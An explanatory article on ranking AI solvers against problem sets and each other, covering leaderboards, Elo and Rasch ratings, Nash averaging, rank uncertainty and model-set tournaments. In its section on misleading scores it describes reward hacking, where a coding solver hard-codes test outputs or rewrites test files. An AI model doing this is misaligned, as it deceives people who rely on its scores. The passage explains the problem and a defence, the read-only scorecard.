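# Improving AI solvers by ranking them against each other and against problem sets

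## What it means to improve solvers by ranking them

Ranking is one of the oldest ways of making AI systems better. People give several systems the same problems, rank them by their scores, and build the next systems from the top-ranked ones. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls competition on leaderboards (lists of systems in order of score) the main way machine learning has advanced.

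A solver here is an AI model, or a model together with the program around it, that attempts problems where success can be scored, such as naming the object in a photograph, fixing a bug, proving a theorem, or winning at checkers. "Weak" and "strong" are relative, so the strong solver in a pair solves more of the given problems.

In each round, the solvers attempt the problems, and a verifier checks their answers mechanically, for example by running a test suite or comparing an answer with a known result. Where no mechanical check exists, a judge (a person or another model) grades the answers. The scores determine the solvers' ranking. Solvers improve only when someone uses these results to produce the next generation, either by dropping the lowest-ranked solvers and making altered copies of the winner, or by training a model on the attempts that scored well. The new solvers then attempt the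 problems again.

Public benchmarks set the exam in advance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits that the solver has to identify. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so MNIST no longer ranks good solvers in a useful order, which is usually called saturation. The four components don't include what people do with the leaderboard afterwards, which is the step that turns a measurement into a means of improvement.

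### Three solvers and ten problems

Suppose three solvers attempt the same ten problems, and a tick marks a correct answer.

| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 3 |
| Middle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Strong | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 8 |

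Each row gives a solver's total, and the totals give the ranking. The columns show which problems did the work. All three solvers get problems 1 and 2, and none gets problem 10, so these contribute nothing to the order: without them the totals would be 1, 3 and 6, and the ranking would be the same. Problems 3 to 5 separate the weak solver from the other two, and problems 6 to 8 separate the strong one from the rest. (Problem 10 may still be worth keeping, since a later solver could be the first to crack it.)

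Problem 9 is odd because only the weak solver gets it right. That could be luck, a mistake in the answer key, or a real skill that the better solvers lack, and we can't tell which from the total of 3. That column is probably worth checking before discarding the weak solver.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write a score of this kind as an empirical error. For a solver *f* and *n* problems with questions *x* and correct answers *y*, it is

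$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where, in this example, ℓ is 0 for a solved problem and 1 for a failed one. The strong solver's empirical error is therefore 0.2. But nobody cares about these ten problems for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over new problems from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are enough to get from one to the other: the evaluation problems are independent of the solver (so nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Ten is not many. If the strong solver would solve 80% of such problems in the long run, its score on a random ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and some of the gap between 8 and 5 could easily be chance.

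### Against a problem set, or against other solvers

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two basic kinds of comparison, agent against task and agent against agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) presents both as tables. The first has solvers as rows and problems as columns, like the table above. The second has solvers as both rows and columns, and each cell holds the row solver's result against the column solver.

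The solver-against-solver table can be made from the ten problems. The strong solver beats the weak one on six problems, loses on one (problem 9 again) and ties on three. In chess or checkers, though, there is no list of problems with known answers, and wins and losses may be the only data available.

A solver can improve on a fixed problem set without rising in the ranking. Suppose that a year later each of the three solvers gets two more problems right, for totals of 5, 7 and 10. Their scores show the improvement, but their order hasn't changed, and a table of who beats whom might not have changed either. The strong solver now has a perfect score, so the problem set can't measure any further improvement. Opponents can still challenge it, as long as they keep improving too.

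A solver can also rise in the ranking without getting much better overall. For example, a checkers program might learn a trap that one rival always falls into. It would then win every game against that rival and move up, while playing the same as before against everyone else.

Sometimes solvers have no single order from best to worst. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports three trained teams whose results form a circle: A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These percentages include draws, so the circle may be weaker than it looks. Still, a rating, which is one number per team fitted to the results, put B first and A fifth, hiding A's good record against B.

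Both comparisons also depend on which problems and solvers are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues worry about bias from easy tasks and weak agents. For example, if we added six near-copies of problem 9, which the weak solver solves and the strong solver doesn't, the weak solver would lead with 9 out of 16 to the strong solver's 8, although neither solver has changed. Similarly, filling a tournament with copies of one beatable opponent rewards whichever solvers beat it.

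### Keeping the winner, or training on the result

One of two different uses for a ranking is selection, which keeps the better variant and discards the other. Selection needs only the order, and it works on anything that comes in variants, including the program around a model or the code that trains it. It doesn't indicate what to change, so someone or something still has to propose the next variant.

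A training signal changes the solver itself by altering its weights (the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds). Say a solver writes eight answers to one problem and the verifier passes three. Training adjusts the weights so that answers like those three become more likely. Training can also use comparisons, making the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. In the ten-problem example, selection would discard the weak solver along with its answer to problem 9, but training could use that answer to teach the strong solver.

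Both ideas already appear in a checkers program of the 1950s. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it. It started from the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta, which both scored positions by a weighted sum of features. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after about three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, on the assumption that its weights were changing in the wrong direction.

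Wins and losses determined which version was kept, while Alpha's move-by-move adjustments were based on the difference between its first estimate of a position and its estimate after looking further ahead. Training a program against copies or earlier versions of itself is now called self-play. Its best-known later success is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

### Who runs the loop

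Samuel's program ran the whole cycle itself. For most of the field's history, a research community has run it instead, with people proposing the variants and using a public ranking to decide whose ideas to copy.

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace that arrangement to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one of the main funders of early AI research. In their account, researchers had promised to solve translation or object recognition within months or a few years and never came close, so DARPA had to work out whether there had been any progress. In the late 1980s it settled on concrete problems with public training data and a test on unseen data. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the programme manager Charles Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to curate shared speech datasets, and graded success by performance on them. According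 to a talk abstract from the AAAS (2011) meeting, the idea came from a wish to guard against fraud, and it lowered the barriers to entry and sped up communication between scientists.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the rules of the first round, which tested speech recognisers at Carnegie Mellon University and the firm BBN on 100 recorded sentences. The organisers had planned on 1,200, but decided they didn't need so many, given the processing time. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. The rules forbade tuning a system by running it repeatedly on the test sentences. They did allow re-use to compare different grammars or algorithms, though Pallett conceded that re-use on this scale "constitutes training on test material", which is the main weakness of leaderboards.

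Accounts differ on how the tests affected the field. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus writes that state-of-the-art AI failed to beat "dumb" statistical methods in 1987, and that this helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that many people credit Wayne's programme with starting a revolution in speech recognition. The two accounts seem compatible, since a ranking that favours statistical methods is bad for everyone who works on something else.

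ImageNet had a similar effect on computer vision. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The organisers published labelled training images and unlabelled test images, entrants sent their predictions to a server, and the results came out at the end of the competition. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners' top-5 error, the share of images where none of a system's five guesses is right. It was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, won. By 2017 it was down to 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

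After AlexNet won, other groups chose to take up deep neural networks, which kept winning. Each yearly contest acted as one generation of selection, with the results persuading researchers to change methods. The falling error also shows that the whole field improved, which a list of winners would not show. However, Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, so the first part of the fall was not measured on identical tests.

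Automated programs run the same loop much faster. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes autoresearch, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent applies selection to a language model's training code, running unattended overnight. The agent edits the code, trains a model in an experiment of fixed length, keeps or discards the edit based on the model's score, and starts again.

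*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) spells out such rules in full, for a task on recordings of Quran recitation. The agent tries one idea per experiment, runs a fixed scorecard, and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. It stops after about 15 experiments without improvement or when it reaches its budget of 30 experiments or one hour. An agent that uses all 30 gets a score about every two minutes, while an ImageNet entrant waited a year. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the agents receive crashes and failed trials as feedback along with the scores. Without human help during the search, they improved all three public training recipes they started from. Such fast feedback also has a drawback, because a program that consults the scorecard hundreds of times has more chances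 to profit from its quirks.

### How a score can mislead

The standard protection is a held-out set of problems, used only to measure the result and never for training or selection. Prediction contests, such as those on the website Kaggle, often work this way. A public ranking runs throughout the contest, but the winner is whoever scores best on a separate set of test data that no one has used until then.

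Without such a check, it is hard to notice overfitting to the benchmark, which is a gain on the ranking problems that doesn't carry over to new problems of the same kind. Suppose twenty variants of the strong solver are no better than the original, so each has an 80% chance of solving any problem. If all twenty attempt the ten problems, the chance that at least one solves all ten is about 90%, assuming independent attempts. If one does, a program that keeps the top scorer will record a jump from 8 to 10, but the new solver will still average 8 on ten fresh problems.

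Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in the solver's training data or accessible to it during the test. If the training text included a web page with the worked answer to problem 7, the solver may recite it. This can happen by accident, without any competitive pressure, when models train on large parts of the internet. Contamination and overfitting both break the condition that evaluation problems be independent of the solver. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence is tolerable but requires wider error margins or more problems.

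Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. A coding solver told to make a program pass its tests could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If it has access to the test files, it could also rewrite the tests. Fresh tests would expose the hard-coded outputs, but a solver that can edit tests could edit the fresh ones too. This is a good reason to make the scorecard read-only for the agent, as *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* does.

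This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. If a call centre pays its staff per finished call, it will soon have very short calls and angry customers, and the number of finished calls will no longer be a good measure of service. Leaderboards have survived even though they deliberately turn a measure into a target. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", thinks this is because the order of models carried over from one dataset to another even when the scores did not.

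## Turning results into a ranking

The simplest way to rank solvers is to count their wins or the problems they solved. A count is enough when every solver has tried the same problems or has played the same opponents equally often. But most real tables have gaps, because new solvers skip old tests and strong solvers mostly play other strong solvers. Rating systems handle these gaps by assuming a formula that links each solver's rating to its chance of success.

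### Ratings from contests

The usual formula for contests is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every solver a positive strength *s*, and a solver's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A solver of strength 3 should beat a solver of strength 1 three times in four. Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, put the same idea on a scale where gaps add up. If a rating *r* stands for a strength of $10^{r/400}$, the formula becomes

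$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead. A solver that wins 15 games out of 20 has odds of 3 to 1, which implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. But 20 games give only a rough estimate. A 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 53% to 89%, which corresponds to a lead of about 20 to 360 points. If the solver had won all 20 games, no finite lead would fit best, because a bigger lead always makes 20 straight wins more likely.

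Chess organisations adjust ratings as the games come in:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K(S - P)$$

Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *P* is the predicted chance of winning, and *K* is a step size, often 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing. If it wins 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average.

With a finished table of results, it's easier to fit all the ratings at once. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the fitted ratings make each solver's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equal its actual average. So two tables with the same averages produce the same ratings, no matter how much the results for individual pairs differ.

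The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. Ratings can therefore stay the same even if every solver improves, as can a table of who beats whom.

Some old solvers can serve as reference opponents if they are kept frozen, with fixed ratings. Suppose one of them stays at 1000. A new solver that beats it 76% of the time is rated 1200, and a later one that beats it 91% of the time is rated 1400. Eventually the newest solver wins nearly every game, and its rating becomes unreliable because small changes in win rate shift it a lot. Going from 99% to 99.5%, for example, adds about 120 points. The pool therefore needs reference opponents at several levels.

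### Ratings from problem sets

The Rasch model, from educational testing, treats each problem as an opponent. A solver has an ability, a problem has a difficulty, and

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

A solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. This is the Elo formula in different units, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 Elo points.

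Real problems differ in how sharply they react to ability, so a common extension multiplies the gap by a discrimination parameter *a*:

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

With *a* = 3, the chance rises from 5% for a solver one unit below the difficulty to 95% for a solver one unit above it. With *a* = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so the result is weak evidence of which solver is better.

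The extra parameter can change the ranking. If all solvers attempt the same problems, the Rasch model ranks them by how many they solved, so problem 9 in the ten-problem example, which only the weak solver got right, counts as much as any other. Estimating discrimination as well could show that success on problem 9 goes with low ability and reduce its weight, but doing this reliably would take far more than three solvers.

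Abilities and difficulties have to be estimated together, since nobody knows either in advance. Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, and a new model scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. If we set the medium test's difficulty to 0 and every *a* to 1, the old model's ability is 0 and the new model's is 1, which puts the easy test at −2 and the hard test at 2. Because both models took the medium test, the fit can place them on the same scale and predict results that nobody has measured. The new model should get about 95% on the easy test, and the old one about 12% on the hard test.

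*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data held 1,324 scores, so fewer than one in five combinations of model and benchmark had a result. The paper uses the formula with discrimination, but replaces a model's chance of solving one problem with its average score on a whole benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, on a rescaled axis, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

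The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1. It then adjusts them all to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The whole fit takes a few seconds.

As with Elo, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying them all by a positive number and dividing every discrimination by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's discrimination and a difficulty halfway between those abilities, GPT-4 would score about 37% and GPT-5 about 63%.

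Some outside evidence suggests that the fitted abilities are meaningful. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The fitted abilities predicted the logarithm of these horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test.

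The method has known weak spots:

- It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If every model scores near zero, the data show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard.
- The published error bars show how far one value can move before the fit gets 5% worse. They aren't confidence intervals.
- One ability per model hides specialisation. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.
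- Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same.

### Circles and copies

Duplicates cause trouble in contests too, particularly when the results run in a circle. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70% of the time:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
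| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

All three get the same rating, so Elo wrongly predicts an even game for every pair. Adding an exact copy of C, which plays level with the original, shifts the averages even though no solver has changed. A now has two opponents that usually beat it, so its average drops to 43%. B has two opponents that it usually beats, so its average rises to 57%, while each C stays at 50%. A fresh Elo fit would put B about 70 points above A and predict that B beats A 60% of the time, when B actually loses 70% of those games.

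In an improvement loop, most new solvers are near-copies of the last winner. Solvers also sometimes beat each other in a circle, which can make training go in circles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at Zen, a Go program, and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one built on its value network and the other on its policy network. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

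Giving each program two extra numbers to describe circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, correctly identified all three favourites. But a closer fit is expected with more numbers per program, and the method no longer produces a list from best to worst.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with copies. In their method, two players each choose a mix of solvers, such as A half the time and B half the time. Each player's payoff is the average log-odds of their pick beating the other's. An equilibrium is a mix that no other mix beats on average. Each solver's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix, so a solver that scores 0 is evenly matched with the mix on average.

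For the circle above, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a weight of one third each. After a copy of C is added, any way of dividing C's third between the two Cs is also an equilibrium. Nash averaging picks the most even one, which gives them a sixth each. A still meets a version of C a third of the time, and every solver still scores 0.

If one solver has better than even odds against every other solver, the mix contains only that solver, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it. Adding weak opponents therefore doesn't raise any solver's score.

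The method can also rank solvers against problems. One player picks solvers, and the other picks the problems hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues tried it on 20 agents (one of them human) and 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first place with the best programs. They argue that the collection leans towards games that programs are good at, so a plain average had made the programs look better than people.

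For this case, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an equivalent game that is easier to reason about. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces the idea to maximal lotteries, an older voting method, and warns that some extensions to games with more players can lose the protection against copies.

Under Nash averaging, changing one win rate by a percentage point, which is well within the noise of most tournaments, can turn a three-way tie into a clear order that is partly wrong. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost level. If A wins 49.5% of its games against C, all three solvers score 0. If A wins 50.5%, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B's score drops to −1.5, the log-odds of winning 18% of the time. C scores just below 0, so it ranks far above B, even though B beats it 82% of the time.

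Balduzzi and colleagues point out other drawbacks. The weights depend entirely on the solvers and problems in the table, so a skill that no current solver has may count for nothing. Users also can't give more weight to the problems they consider more important. The adversarial weighting may also be a poor fit for training curricula. Nash averaging is probably more useful as a check on a plain average than as the rule for choosing which solvers survive. If removing near-copies changes the order, the original ranking was unreliable.

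### Combining several benchmarks

An overall ranking often has to combine benchmarks that rank solvers differently. Averaging the scores lets a benchmark on which scores range from 20% to 80% dominate one on which they range from 90% to 92%. Rescaling each benchmark by its lowest and highest scores gives them all the same range, but a new lowest scorer can then change the scale for every solver.

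The other option is to ignore the sizes of the gaps and combine only the orders. A common rule counts how often a solver ranks above another one, over all benchmarks and all rivals. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Call the models X, Y and Z, and let N join later:

| Tasks | Order before | Order after N joins |
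|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. N then joins, and the other three keep the same order on every task. But Y beats N on all nine tasks and X beats N on only six, so Y now leads X by 19 wins to 16.

A cleverer rule can't avoid this in general. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, applies to rules that combine several rankings of three or more candidates into one. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions at once: it handles every possible set of rankings, it respects unanimous preferences, it doesn't let one voter decide everything, and its order of any two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem with models as candidates and tasks as voters.

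The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured how rankings by average score and by win count both behave. They defined diversity as how much the order of the models differs from task to task. For averages, they tested stability by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which in expectation shrinks the score gaps between models on that task without changing their order. For win counts, they added weaker models to a list of the top 20%.

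Across seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use win counts, more diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and how far the order could shift was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win counts. On the very diverse OpenLLM leaderboard, at least one model could move by 86% of the length of the list. On SuperGLUE, whose language tasks mostly rank models the same way, the figure was 33%.

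Those are worst cases, because an optimiser chose the noise to do as much damage as possible and could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers. When it could randomise at most half of them, a model could still move by 45% of the length of the OpenLLM list.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) combines different measures of the same answers. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote across the three measures therefore ranks the models in a circle. The paper reports such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, although it searched for sets of three measures that produce them.

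They also identify conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent order. One is that the models can be arranged in a single line so that, on every measure, one model is best and the others get steadily worse the further they are from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tried.

For an improvement loop on a fixed set of benchmarks, a plain average seems the safer default, because adding a weak variant can't change the order of the other solvers. A second rule is also worth trying. If two solvers swap places under it, each does better on some of the benchmarks, and someone has to decide which benchmarks matter more.

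### How sure is a rank?

A rank needs an error bar as much as a score does. Most methods start by comparing solvers in pairs. Suppose one solver gets 150 of 200 problems and another gets 140. They agree on most problems, so the comparison depends on the 17 that only the first solved and the 7 that only the second solved. The lead of 10 has a standard error of about 5 problems, so a lead this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. Treating the scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems would give a standard error of about 9, and the lead would be hard to distinguish from chance.

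Ranking a list of solvers takes many comparisons, and a few will look convincing by luck, so each comparison has to meet a stricter standard. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's procedure to set that standard. For a 95% interval and four rivals, the smallest of the four p-values in each direction must be below 0.025 ÷ 4, the next below 0.025 ÷ 3, and so on. The 2% result above would pass only if the other three comparisons in the same direction had already passed.

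The rest is counting. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the solvers that are certainly better set a limit on how high a solver can rank, and those that are certainly worse set a limit on how low:

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \text{number certainly better}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = \text{number of solvers} - \text{number certainly worse}$$

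Suppose we compare five solvers, including ours. If one is certainly better than ours and two are certainly worse, ours ranks second or third, because the comparison with the remaining solver is unresolved. The same method works for Elo-style ratings. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts a pair as unresolved when the interval for the difference between their ratings contains zero.

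The bootstrap, which resamples the results many times and records the ranks each time, is easier than the pairwise method but less reliable. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no solvers were tied, but only about 66% of the time when some were. The pairwise method stayed at about 98% even with ties. This matters for improvement loops because ties are common when the solvers are small variations on each other.

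An interval also depends on what counts as one observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each subject and 100 ways of wording the prompt. When every answer counted as a separate observation, each model had a rank of its own. When each subject counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis covers only those exact questions and prompts, but people usually want to know about new subjects of the same kind, which the second analysis also covers.

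They also suggest setting a minimum difference that matters, such as two percentage points. With enough data, even a trivial lead becomes statistically clear.

Some intervals have a 95% chance of being right for one solver chosen in advance, and others have a 95% chance of being right for every solver on the list at once. Picking the top solver after seeing the results calls for the second kind, which is wider. Even these intervals don't account for variants that someone tried and left off the list.

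## Finding problems that separate weak from strong solvers

As the ten-problem example showed, a problem can't help rank solvers if they all get it right or all get it wrong. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that rates models as judges of conversations, drops any item on which all the current models reach the same verdict.

Problems differ in how well they distinguish strong solvers from weak ones. A solver's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and the problem's separation is the gap between the strong solver's pass rate and the weak solver's.

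| Kind of problem | Strong | Weak | Gap | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 220 |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 6 |
| Hard | 5% | 0% | 5 points | 76 |

The last column shows roughly how many problems of each kind the two solvers would have to attempt, once each, before the strong solver's expected lead reached twice its standard error. For pass rates *p* and *q*, that number is

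$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}$$

Six problems of medium difficulty separate a weak solver from a strong one as well as 220 easy problems do. The gap between the solvers' pass rates is the same on easy and hard problems, but separating them takes only about a third as many hard problems, because the weak solver fails every hard one and its results add no noise. If its pass rate on hard problems really is zero, a single success on one is enough to tell the two solvers apart.

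A gap between two solvers' success rates may be luck if it is measured from only a few attempts. Suppose two equally good solvers each have a 50% chance of solving a problem and make four attempts each. The first solver will come out at least 50 percentage points ahead about 14% of the time. Someone who tries 100 such problems and keeps those where the first solver leads by that much will therefore keep about 14 that don't separate the solvers, and will need new attempts to identify them.

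### How a fixed set stops separating

As solvers improve, hard problems become moderately hard and then easy, so a fixed set separates the best solvers only for a while. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reports that language models now score above 90% on MMLU and introduces a harder exam in response, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

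GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, quickly became too easy to separate the best models. Henniger and Poesia (2026) report in *The Token Games* that the best models already scored close to 90% a year after GPQA's release. They list scores of 92.0% for GPT-5.4 and 93.5% for GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, one version of the set. By the formula above, telling these two models apart would take about 2,400 similar questions.

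Replacing questions that no longer separate solvers is expensive and may not help for long. HLE's organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers in maths moved from the older sets GSM8K and MATH to problems from live competitions, but models are already doing well on the newly released AIME 2026 problems.

A very hard problem set is of little use for ranking models at the start. If the best model solves two or three problems out of 50, that barely distinguishes it from a model that solves none. The set can rank the leading models only after they begin to solve more of the problems and before they solve nearly all of them.

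All this applies to scores that record only right and wrong answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that the way a model solves easy problems carries information about how it will do on harder ones. The method compares transcripts of the model's correct answers with those of earlier models. Removing any one third of a transcript didn't ruin the predictions, but the method can fail when a new model works very differently from earlier ones. If people can still write harder problems, using those is probably simpler for an improvement loop.

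### Solvers that set each other problems

In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior exchanged sets of thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all thirty he received, and Fior solved none. Several recent protocols likewise have every AI model set problems for the others, so the problems can get harder as the models improve.

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) tests how well models predict what a piece of code will output. The tournament had six models and ran for 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes a program and nine wrong answers, and a sandbox (an isolated place to run code) runs the program to find the right answer. Each model has three tries to write a program that runs and isn't too similar to its earlier ones.

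All six models, including the setter, then answer the question. Each model chooses between the right answer and three of the wrong ones, repeatedly and with different options, until the estimate of its accuracy has a standard deviation below 0.05. This takes about 100 answers for a model that is right half the time. Between any two models, the more accurate one wins the question, unless they are within 0.05 of each other, in which case they draw. These results are used to calculate each model's TrueSkill rating, which consists of an estimate of its skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead, while some of the other five were too close to tell apart.

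Henniger and Poesia's The Token Games uses duels instead. The setter writes a Python function that returns true or false, and supplies an input that makes it return true. The solver sees the function and has to find any input that works. In one duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the problem of finding whole numbers *u* and *v* with $u^2 - 61v^2 = 1$ and *v* above $10^{17}$, but lost the round because its own solution contained a multiplication error.

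If the setter's solution fails, the solver gets a point. If it works and the solver fails, the setter gets a point. If both succeed, nobody scores. The models swap roles after every round and can see the earlier puzzles and results. The model with more points after 14 rounds wins. Eighteen models played 918 duels, which cost about $2,350 in total. On an Elo scale with Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed at 1000, GPT-5.4 came first with 1746, GPT-5.5 second with 1445 and GPT-4o last with 135.

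For MathDuels, Xu and colleagues had 19 models write 30 maths problems each. Each model first writes a prompt for producing a hard problem in a given field, then uses it to write a problem and an answer, and finally rewrites the problem to make it harder. In a test with four strong models as setters, solvers got 5.1% of the problems wrong when the setter wrote them in a single step, and 25.0% after the full procedure.

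Every model except the setter attempts each problem, and a program checks whether its answer matches the setter's. If any answer differs, a model judge (GPT-5.4) decides whether the problem has one clear answer and which candidate answer is right. The judge threw out 11 of the 570 problems. The ratings come from a Rasch fit to the other 559. A model's setting rating is the average difficulty of the problems it set, and its overall rating is the mean of its solving and setting ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it set much harder problems. About 39% of the problems didn't help separate weak from strong solvers, because every model except the setter solved them.

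SepaRank, which Jerry Han, Elad Hazan and colleagues at Princeton published in 2026, rewards models for setting questions on which the solvers disagree. Eleven models played ten 20-round games with questions written as short programs, and ten more with questions in plain English. In each round, every model sets one question whose answer is 0 or 1 and commits to an answer. Five other models then state the probability that the committed answer is 1.

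The newsletter arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, gives the scoring rules. For *m* solvers with reports $p_i$, average report $\bar{p}$ and committed answer *y*,

$$\text{setter's reward} = \frac{4}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar{p})^2 \qquad \text{solver's loss} = (p_i - y)^2$$

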